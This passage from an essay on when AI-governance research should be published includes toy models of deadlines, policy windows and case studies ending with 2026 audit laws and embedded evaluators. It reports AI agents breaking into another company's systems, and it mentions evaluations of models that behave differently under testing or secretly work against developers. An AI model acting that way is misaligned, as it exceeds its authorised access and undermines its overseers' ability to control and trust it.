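A second report that summer came out on 26 August, just over six weeks after the events it studied ended on 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises before publishing. Two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another safety research group.

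Both teams could work quickly because they were asking what the agents had done, and the records already existed. They didn't have to recruit participants or wait for effects to appear. AISI could also act on its own findings without first having to persuade anyone. In the same report, it announced tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of its tests.

Questions about causes and remedies take longer. AISI could not yet say how likely such behaviour was under other conditions, and its analysis continued after publication. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months. It would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR proposes narrower first investigations so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.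 The second premise is false for questions about those basic facts when the reader can act on their own authority. But a legislator deciding what to require of AI developers also needs to know about causes and remedies, and will get those answers later.

### Shelf life

Analysis can be out of date by the time it arrives, even if the decision is still open. It stays accurate enough to act on for a limited time, and a slow study uses up part of that time before anyone reads it. In early 2025, Lintz argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that events over a few months had made many existing AI governance strategies obsolete.

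Many people had assumed in their plans, often without noticing it, that Washington would have another Democratic administration, but Donald Trump won the election. The Chinese company DeepSeek weakened strategies that relied on a long American lead over China when it reproduced OpenAI's new reasoning method at low cost and published most of the details. Lintz had last heard that the lead was about two years, and now estimated it at 3 to 12 months. People also expected advanced AI sooner than before, so he advised readers to heavily discount any plan that needed several years of work.

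Parts of the post may already have been out of date when it appeared. Lintz predicted that people outside the AI companies would increasingly lose access to the best models and that safety researchers inside them would matter more. A commenter objected that the previous year was evidence against many of these claims. To the commenter, openly available models seemed closer to the state of the art than before, and researchers in the companies seemed mostly worse placed to do research than those outside. This is one person's impression, but readers might have used predictions like these to choose a job.

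Figures about particular models go out of date first. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported a best score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The broader judgement by Bengio and colleagues, that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off, has held up.

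The laboratory trial will probably age in the same uneven way. Its completion rates describe models from mid-2025, but officials have nothing newer of the kind, because nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models by October 2026. Two other results could last longer. High scores on biology benchmarks had overstated how much a beginner would gain in the laboratory, and a count of intermediate steps revealed some benefit that the pass-or-fail results had missed. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A future team could use the same step count to test newer models.

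A judgement can also become outdated without anyone noticing. AISI had allowed its test agents open access to the internet because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it didn't reassess that risk quickly enough as the models became more capable. Authors can reduce this danger by writing down which assumptions a recommendation depends on. For example, advice to seek a federal licensing law may be useless the day after an election, but it stays useful for longer if it also covers what to do under an administration that opposes regulation.

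### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for good evidence has a drawback, now called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Wheeler gives the example of online platforms. Governments failed to set expectations for them early on, and in his view the same companies are now moving to dominate AI.

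More researchers would not remove the dilemma, because some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, that effects on productivity and revenue take longer to appear, and that researchers then need time to collect the data. A government can pay for more economists to study AI's effect on employment, but they can't measure job losses that haven't happened.

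The dilemma is less severe for repeated choices. Developers can apply what they learn from one release to the next, so ignorance at the start does limited damage. The dilemma is worst for choices that people make once and early, such as who will control the first systems that can do AI research without human help. Most of the evidence for those choices may come from the systems themselves, after somebody already controls them.

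### How much rigour a deadline allows

A simple model shows how the time left should affect the length of a study. It is an illustration, and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that an analysis has reached a quality of 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*) after *t* months of work. Quality starts at zero and approaches 1, a perfect answer, with smaller gains each month. The constant *k* is larger for harder questions, and after *k* months the analysis has reached a quality of 63%. Suppose also that the decision falls with the same probability *h* each month, so that the average time left is 1/*h* months, and that the researchers publish once, when they stop. The expected quality of the advice is then

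e^(−*ht*) × (1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)),

where the first factor is the chance that the decision is still open. Another month of work pays as long as it raises the quality by a larger proportion than *h*. The gain and the risk balance at

*t* = *k* ln(1 + 1/(*hk*)).

For a question with *k* = 12, the model gives these results.

| | Average time left: 24 months (*h* = 1/24) | Average time left: 6 months (*h* = 1/6) |
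|---|---|---|
| Best time to stop | 13 months | 5 months |
| Quality at that point | 67% | 33% |
| Chance that the decision is still open | 58% | 44% |
| Expected quality of the advice | 38% | 15% |
| Expected quality if officials can always use the latest draft | 67% | 33% |

If researchers have six months left on average, they should publish after five months, when their answer is a third as good as a perfect one. Working for 13 months instead would lower the expected quality from 15% to 7% of a perfect answer. If the average time left is 24 months, however, stopping after five months gives an expected quality of 27%, compared with 38% after 13 months. Researchers who think the two averages are equally likely should stop after about nine months.

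Officials also need time to absorb a result. If this takes a fixed number of months, it lowers the expected quality but leaves the best stopping time unchanged, because the delay reduces quality by the same proportion whenever the research ends. A six-month lag would reduce an expected quality of 38% to 30%, and one of 15% to 5%. The conclusion about stopping time depends on *h* being constant. If a vote has a fixed date, each month of lag leaves one less month for research. If the decision becomes more likely every month, which may be true of the conditions on automated AI research, a lag pushes publication into riskier months and the researchers should stop sooner.

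The last row of the table shows why interim updates help. If officials could always use the latest draft, nobody would have to choose a stopping time, and the expected quality would be 1/(1 + *hk*), roughly double what a single publication achieves in either column. Real updates do worse because writing each one takes time away from research, and a minister's office will not read a new draft every week.

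### Hasty advice and late advice

In this model even poor advice has some value, but in practice it can do harm, which is why Flynn wanted most concrete proposals to wait. If advice is instead worth its quality minus *c*, advice of quality below *c* is worse than none, and the best stopping time comes *k* ln(1/(1 − *c*)) later. With *k* = 12 and *c* = 0.2, that is 2.7 months, whether the average time left is 24 months or 6. The risk of harm justifies some extra work even under a short deadline, but it doesn't justify waiting for certainty.

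How large *c* should be depends on whether people could undo the decision. It should be large for advice to publish a model's weights, which the developer can't take back, and small for advice on an internal rule that a company reviews every few months.

One reader of Flynn's essay replied at the time that keeping quiet would not stop officials from making policy. Other groups, which cared less about getting the answer right, would make recommendations and gain influence with those officials, who would then be harder to reach. The reader also thought it was best to make reversible mistakes early, when they do less damage and people can learn from them, but conceded that we often don't know in advance which mistakes are reversible.

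The history of the AI Act partly supports the view that strategic analysis arrives too late. European officials drafted the law in 2021 without waiting for strategists. But the draft didn't fit ChatGPT, the most important AI product of 2022, and negotiators could fix it because it hadn't yet passed. A faster legislature might have had to start again.

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to monitor and correct. For AI policy, this suggests putting expiry dates into rules that rest on hurried analysis. If a government adopts a reporting requirement for 18 months based on a short memo, it will have to decide again when the requirement expires. Researchers who start a thorough study on the day the rule takes effect would have about a year to finish it and six months to get it read.

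## When prepared analysis has been used, and when it came too late

Officials can use a study within weeks if it is already finished when they start looking. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which asked why the US government takes up some subjects and ignores others. He described three largely independent processes. Problems gain and lose attention, often because of an accident or an alarming statistic. Specialists develop and revise proposals for years, whether or not anybody in power has asked for them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and the strength of interest groups.

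A government adopts a proposal when people are worried about a problem, a workable answer exists, and politicians want to act, all at the same time. Kingdon called these moments policy windows. They usually close quickly, because attention moves on or because officials feel they have done enough. People with a proposal ready wait for a window, then present the proposal as the answer to whatever problem opened the window, even if they wrote it to solve a different problem. Anyone who starts a study on the day of an accident has to compete with proposals that are already written.

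Some AI safety advocates have prepared for policy windows. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that for years most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. Advocates, including his own company, therefore concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which would keep options open or "tee up a fast reaction in the future".

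A hypothetical example shows how much being ready can matter. Suppose that policy windows on some subject open at random, once every two years on average, and that a study is finished today. It can have an effect if a policy window opens while the study is still accurate and the underlying choice is still open. If *a* is the monthly chance that a policy window opens, *h* the monthly chance that the choice closes for good, and *s* the study's shelf life in months, the chance of this is

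*a*/(*a* + *h*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *h*)*s*)).

| Shelf life | Average time left: 36 months | Average time left: 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 18% |
| 24 months | 49% | 32% |
| Unlimited, because the authors keep updating it | 60% | 33% |

Even if the choice will stay open for only 12 months on average, a finished study that stays accurate has a one-in-three chance of meeting a policy window. A study that still needs 18 months of work has a 7% chance, even if it then stays accurate indefinitely. The deadline hardly matters for a study that goes out of date in six months, because it will probably be out of date before anybody asks for it.

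If Kingdon is right, influence is also hard to prove, because many groups circulate similar proposals for years and a law can resemble a paper that had no effect on it. For each case below, we need to know whether documents connect the analysis to the decision, whether officials or companies would have decided the same way without it, and whether the effect lasted.

### Nuclear weapons

The Franck Report was finished on 11 June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima but after the decision to use the atomic bomb. Its authors were scientists in Chicago working on the bomb, led by the physicist James Franck. They advised against using it to make Japan surrender, because they thought the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long and a nuclear arms race would follow.

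The committee that advised the Secretary of War had already recommended, on 1 June, that the United States use the bomb without warning. Its scientific panel considered alternatives in mid-June and found none acceptable, and the committee then confirmed its advice. The Franck Report reached the right part of the government but did not change the outcome. It was right about the arms race, which suggests that a more accurate report would not have done any better. An earlier report might have done better, and little of the Franck Report's reasoning about secrecy and rivalry depended on anything learned in 1945.

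In July, Leo Szilard, another physicist in Chicago, made a second attempt. He collected signatures from 70 scientists for a petition asking President Truman to let Japan respond to the surrender terms before using the bomb. The petition never made it up the chain of command to Truman.

Szilard's earlier attempt, in 1939, was much better timed. He drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs, and it reached the president. But the full American bomb programme began about three years later and by another route, so it is doubtful that the letter was decisive. People tend to remember it as a success because the United States eventually did what it recommended.

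In 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed international control of nuclear weapons. The US government took a version of their plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union vetoed it. The analysis had persuaded the government that commissioned it, but the plan also needed Soviet agreement. Research on an AI treaty between the United States and China could likewise persuade one government but not the other.

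RAND's study of air bases has a much better reputation. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined where the United States should base the bombers it planned to have from 1956 to 1961. They worked out how costs and losses would depend on each base's distance from its targets, its supplies and the places from which an enemy could attack it. Admirers credit the study with changing the Air Force's basing policy. The study is good evidence of what RAND advised but can't show how that advice affected the Air Force's actions, so it doesn't count as a success here.

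The bomber study does show how soon good advice can become outdated. Two months before its publication date, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned colleagues that the defences planned or recommended for bombers in the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles. They had begun studying the question about four or five months earlier. Even if the Air Force had followed the bomber study perfectly, it would have needed new advice within a few years, and the same people were already working on it.

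### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

AI companies quickly adopted the idea of capability thresholds. A company that uses them tests each model for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or copying itself to other computers. The company promises not to release a model that has one of these abilities until stronger safeguards are in place. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it credited ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, with the broader framework that had inspired the policy.

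The link between the proposal and the decision is therefore well documented. It is harder to say what Anthropic would have done without the proposal. Its founders already worried about dangerous AI, so they would probably have written some safety policy anyway. The effect on other companies may have been larger. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy was the first of its kind, and other leading developers then released their own versions. OpenAI did so within three months. Officials had started asking companies for safety plans that autumn, and companies could copy an existing plan.

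The policy influenced Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. After tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons, the company used its "AI Safety Level 3" protections for the first time. But it had also loosened one of its promises. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4, including its early-warning tests, before reaching level 3. The policy in force when Opus 4 came out had only broad thresholds for level 4. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024.

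Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had lasted about two years and five months, and no model had triggered it.

Other parts of the policy survived. Anthropic still publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 also requires certain developers to have safety frameworks and report safety incidents, so what began as a voluntary promise is now partly a legal duty. The analysis had a lasting effect on what companies measure and publish, but a much weaker one on whether they would stop, because the company that made the promise could withdraw it without anyone's consent.

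### Audit measures before and after the break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found four days later that its agents had probably been responsible. By the end of September, Illinois and California had new laws on AI auditors, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and six companies had signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors. The break-in did not necessarily cause all of these changes.

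The attack can't have caused the Illinois law, because Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, five days before the attack began. The state legislature had already passed it as Senate Bill 315 when Edinger (2026) described it on 9 June in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. The law requires developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to have their safety practices independently audited every year. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, traces the law to similar bills in California and New York. Illinois went ahead even though President Trump had warned the states six months earlier not to regulate AI, according to Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

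California's two laws were also well under way. Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1405 both dated from February 2025. The legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August because its session ended that day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two auditing bills on 9 September. He would have had to decide on them that month even if no agent had attacked anyone.

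Senate Bill 813 lets California approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations, that assess AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a similar arrangement in 2019 called "regulatory markets", in which a government licenses private regulators and checks that they achieve the results it wants. Amodei used the same term in June 2026 when he suggested that authorised private organisations could test frontier models. The law closely resembles the 2019 paper, but California might have acted without it. Legislators who don't want companies to "grade" their "own homework", as Bauer-Kahan put it in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, can borrow the idea of an auditor from accounting.

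In 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill on frontier AI that would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards by the size of a model without properly considering whether people were using it in high-risk settings. The laws he did sign are much weaker. They regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require any company to have one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, the company can mention its audit in court, where the audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

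The break-in may have made the bills easier to sign. La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial* reports that the state government cited recent incidents as a reason for controls. OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have supported them if it hadn't been embarrassed in July.

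The summer's events probably had more influence on how fast California would carry out the laws. On 18 September, nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered state officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies, on a "kill switch" for their models, and on making companies report more cases of losing control of an AI system. He could speed up the deadlines within days because legislators had spent a year and a half on the bills that set them, whereas a research paper alone would have given an official no deadlines to bring forward.

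### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The companies' pledges came after the break-in and were partly a response to it. On 12 September Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies as a first step towards slower development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

Researchers had argued for deeper access well before this. Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this arrangement: a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites a paper from January 2024 and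 a post by METR from January 2025 that had already criticised testing only the final version. The break-in fitted this criticism well, since it happened during development and a test of the final model could not have prevented it.

METR provides the clearest connection between earlier work and the decision. It had argued publicly for testing before release, and it spent the following year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic later chose METR to embed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge and 13 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The two organisations could hardly have agreed on access that quickly if they had never worked together. However, Apollo made its list of precedents after the pledge, and it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. The list shows that the argument existed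 earlier, but not that Amodei relied on it.

Anthropic's arrangement is fairly close to what the companies promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

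METR's 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was the first important result of this access, but it was heavily redacted. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, which experts told Reuters makes the evaluator less independent.

OpenAI has given its evaluators less. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. For example, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

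Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She also said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that it expected to deepen these relationships and that assessors could ask to talk to more of its staff.

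Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. Within two months of the September pledge, OpenAI had started measuring itself against the White House accord, which asks for less. Mowshowitz noticed that the company's announcement mentioned the accord and left out the pledge.

### The White House accord

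President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, eleven weeks after the disclosure. Each company agreed to have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and a board committee that receives the reports.

The accord has no obvious source among the earlier proposals for AI. Listed companies have long used much the same four layers for their accounts, so the drafters may have copied corporate practice. The government had also taken an interest in outside scrutiny before the break-in. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which officials could examine frontier models before release. The summer's incidents probably influenced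 at least one sentence in the accord, the one asking companies to make sure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways, which is roughly what had happened to Hugging Face.

Most of the details were missing in September. The document names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A board committee at each company would aim to review compliance by the same date.

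That leaves an opening for analysis that was not available in September. Somebody has to decide what the auditors will look for, and a group that already has a tested method can offer it now. Apollo Research published such a method, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the day after the signing. Under this method, a developer states specific claims about the safety of its models, outside evaluators try to confirm or disprove each one, and the public gets a report. Apollo took many of the principles from auditing in other high-risk industries. It also warned that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if the findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

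| Measure | In motion before 16 July 2026? | Earlier idea | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Yes, signed on 6 July | Bills in California and New York | State law, with annual audits |
| California Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 | Yes, before the legislature since 2025 | Regulatory markets; the audits in the bill vetoed in 2024 | State law, but no company has to have an audit; officials must publish criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 |
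| Embedded evaluators | Partly, through METR's reviews at Anthropic | Criticism of testing only the final model | METR has broad access at Anthropic; four groups have narrower access at OpenAI |
| The accord's external auditor | Not visibly | Corporate auditing | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December |

### Whether the audit measures will last

The state laws soon faced a challenge in Congress. One week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Anyone with a draft ready can use a policy window, including people who want fewer rules. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA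 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

The November elections made this change more important because Democrats will control the House from January. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Pritzker has asked the new Congress to build on state laws such as his own rather than override them. The audit laws are therefore safer than they looked in July, though Trump would still have to sign any federal bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

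A state can also undo its own work, as Colorado did. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have required companies to assess the effects of their systems each year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement without either duty, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It was therefore too early to count the 2024 law as a success for the research behind it. California could undo its laws too, because it has yet to write most of the rules that would give them practical effect.

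### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

Cases like these are a biased sample, because people forget the reports that nobody read. The problem is especially severe for the 2026 measures, since a government or company agreed to each of them. If we start from adopted measures and search for earlier proposals that resemble them, we will nearly always find some.

This bias affects the nuclear cases less, since most of them are failures. But they are still famous cases, because Franck had a Nobel Prize, Szilard had Einstein's help, and historians have studied nearly everything written about the bomb in 1945. Even a list of failures would leave out an unknown author whose memo went unread.

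The cases can still support the claim that prepared analysis is sometimes used quickly, because that claim needs only one good example. Capability thresholds are the best example. Documents connect the proposal to the policy, Anthropic adopted it within months, and parts of it are still in use three years later. Embedded evaluators are a weaker example, because the connection depends mostly on METR's working relationship with Anthropic. Neither case shows that Anthropic would have acted differently without the analysis.

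We can learn very little from these cases about how often prepared analysis is used, because that would require counting all the proposals, including the ones that failed. The nearest available count covers state legislation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, found 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law, about one in nine. The rate for research must be lower, since a bill already has a legislator behind it and most papers never get that far.

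Even this count depends on its date. California's two auditing bills counted as failures at the end of 2025 but became law nine months later. Colorado's law would have counted as a success in 2024. Researchers who judge a proposal a year after publishing it will often mistake an eventual success for a failure, or the reverse.

A fairer test uses a list of proposals written before anyone knew which would succeed. Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 qualifies because it came out before the break-in. As Amodei described it, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report serious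 incidents promptly.

Six months later, after the most alarming AI incident so far, outside evaluation had made progress, but mainly as a voluntary practice in which each company picks its evaluator. California already required prompt reporting from some developers, and Newsom was considering extending that requirement. Congress had not required testing or given the government the power to block a model. Anthropic had a finished draft, plenty of money to promote it and direct access to the White House, while most researchers who prepare for the next policy window will have only the draft.

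## Which work is worth more early and which later

Anyone who wants a draft ready for the next policy window has to choose its subject before knowing what officials will ask for. Starting early makes the draft more likely to be ready, but also more likely to answer the wrong question. The philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined this trade-off in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole long-term future.) He found one general reason to delay work and four reasons to do certain kinds of work early.

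### Ord's five considerations

The reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what work on it will be useful. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that another part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She couldn't have known any of this, but starting so early exposed her to more bad luck than necessary.

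Course setting, which means finding out whether a person or a movement is heading in the right direction, is worth more early because a correction improves every later year of work. Ord's example was a movement that trains specialists to combat one risk when it should be training people who could work on several. He counted his own essay as course setting. Much strategic analysis is also course setting, especially work on broad questions whose answers determine what other researchers should study.

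Self-improvement is anything that makes a person or organisation permanently more capable and takes little to maintain. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end because the graduate has more years to use it. Ord considered lowering the risk of collapse particularly important for an organisation.

Growth means using work now to obtain more work later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Persuading people to join a cause can increase the available work much faster, because some of them recruit others, and Ord thought that an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours later. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart, and that growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

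The last consideration is serial depth, the number of steps that people must do one after another. Builders can't start the tenth storey before the ninth. If research on a risk has many such steps, it has to begin early, no matter how many researchers are available at the end.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for the decades after that. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or a better direction could have ten times as much value. He had no data for either figure. Still, several smaller losses could combine to remove nine tenths of the value. If each of the four ways the imaginary researcher could waste her time removed 44% of the remaining value, less than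 a tenth would be left.

He allowed some exceptions. Early research on a specific risk can show whether the risk is credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or give a young movement something concrete to raise money for. In each case the benefit comes through course setting or growth, so the exceptions fit his general rule.

### When only a few years are left

Ord's advice depended on his assumption that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts in which the median respondent expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050.

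Work to grow the field loses most of its advantage when time is short. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, an hour of work on growth becomes 11 to 265 hours after 25 years, but only 1.3 to 2 hours after three. Forethought also thinks that outreach to school pupils and students, and support for candidates for junior political office, are much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Those candidates need years to reach a more influential office.

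For self-improvement, we can work out how much the training has to achieve. If somebody has *T* years left and spends *k* of them training, the training pays only if it multiplies their later output by more than

*T* / (*T* − *k*).

If 30 years are left, a four-year degree has to raise output by 15% to make up for the time spent studying. If five years are left, the graduate has one year to use the degree and would have to become five times as productive.

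The same formula applies to a team that stops its other work to reconsider its direction. To make up for the time it takes, a year-long review has to make the remaining work 3% more valuable when 30 years are left and 50% more valuable when three are left. A one-month review with three years left has to make it only 3% more valuable. Course setting is therefore still worthwhile under a short deadline if people can do it quickly, and even a slow review may be worthwhile if one person writes it while hundreds of others carry on working.

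Nearsightedness matters less when the decisive AI systems are close, because an analyst who expects them within three years can name the companies that will probably build them and read the laws that will apply. If each of the four possible losses takes 10% of the value of specific research instead of 44%, about two thirds of that value remains. Some is still lost because a plan can become obsolete within a few months, as Lintz argued had happened by early 2025.

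In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. His expected date has hardly changed since 2014, but the decade he had set aside for course setting and growth is over. By his own schedule, specific research should now have a larger share of the effort.

Ord still defends some slow projects. A book needs about five years to have an effect, including the time to find a publisher and readers, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. Ord later told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, which would matter little if its impact would otherwise be ten times that of the alternative. This argument depends on having a wide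 spread of possible dates, so it doesn't work for someone who is sure that three years are left.

### How much extra staff can shorten a project

Serial depth was the consideration Ord was least certain about. Examples from business led him to think a project might need a head start of a couple of years at most, but he didn't know how serially deep research on AI risk would be.

Constantin (2015), in *AI timelines and strategies*, argued that the value of starting a basic research programme that takes 10 to 20 years depends on when strong AI arrives. If strong AI is 10 years away, the programme is fairly pointless. If it is about 50 years away, starting now is a good idea, and if it is more than 100 years away, the programme can wait. The argument assumes that nobody can speed the programme up. If more researchers could finish it in five years, it would be worth starting even with 10 years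 left.

A rough formula shows when they could. Suppose a study has *s* months of steps that must follow one another and *w* person-months of work that people can share out. With *n* researchers it takes about

*s* + *w*/*n* months.

If a project has six months of serial work (*s* = 6) and 36 researcher-months of work that can be divided (*w* = 36), three researchers need 18 months and twelve need nine. A hundred researchers would still need more than six months, and the formula leaves out the time they would spend coordinating. In strategic analysis, the serial steps might include agreeing on the question, waiting for evidence from the next model and answering the first round of objections. Flynn's disentanglement research is an extreme case of serial work, because he thought it had to come before most other work.

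Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, examines the same limit in technological research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In one example, engineers try to make a robot factory produce robots more quickly. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the limit. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

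Trammell points out that researchers have barely measured how many people or AI agents can usefully work on a problem together. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period to see at what size the added agents mostly duplicate work. Without such measurements, the safest course for a study with a deadline is to start with the steps that must be done in order, since a larger budget can speed up the work that can be divided later.

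### Diminishing returns and Cotton-Barratt's first model

Ord later added a note to his essay with a reason for early specific research that he had missed, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution matters more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this argument into two models that compare work aimed at early AI with work aimed at late AI.

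Both start from the problem of unknown difficulty. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt considered problems that somebody will solve once people have put in a certain amount of work, when nobody knows even roughly how much. He gave the example of building an economical fusion reactor. Suppose that the least work that could plausibly be enough is *x* researcher-years, that the most is *y*, and that every tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the true figure. The chance that a total effort of *z* researcher-years solves the problem is then

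ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

If *x* is 10 and *y* is 100,000, there are four tenfold increases in effort between them, so each adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The first increase, from 10 researcher-years to 100, takes 90 more researcher-years, while the last, from 10,000 to 100,000, takes 90,000 more for the same gain.

The value of one extra researcher-year is the slope of this curve, which is

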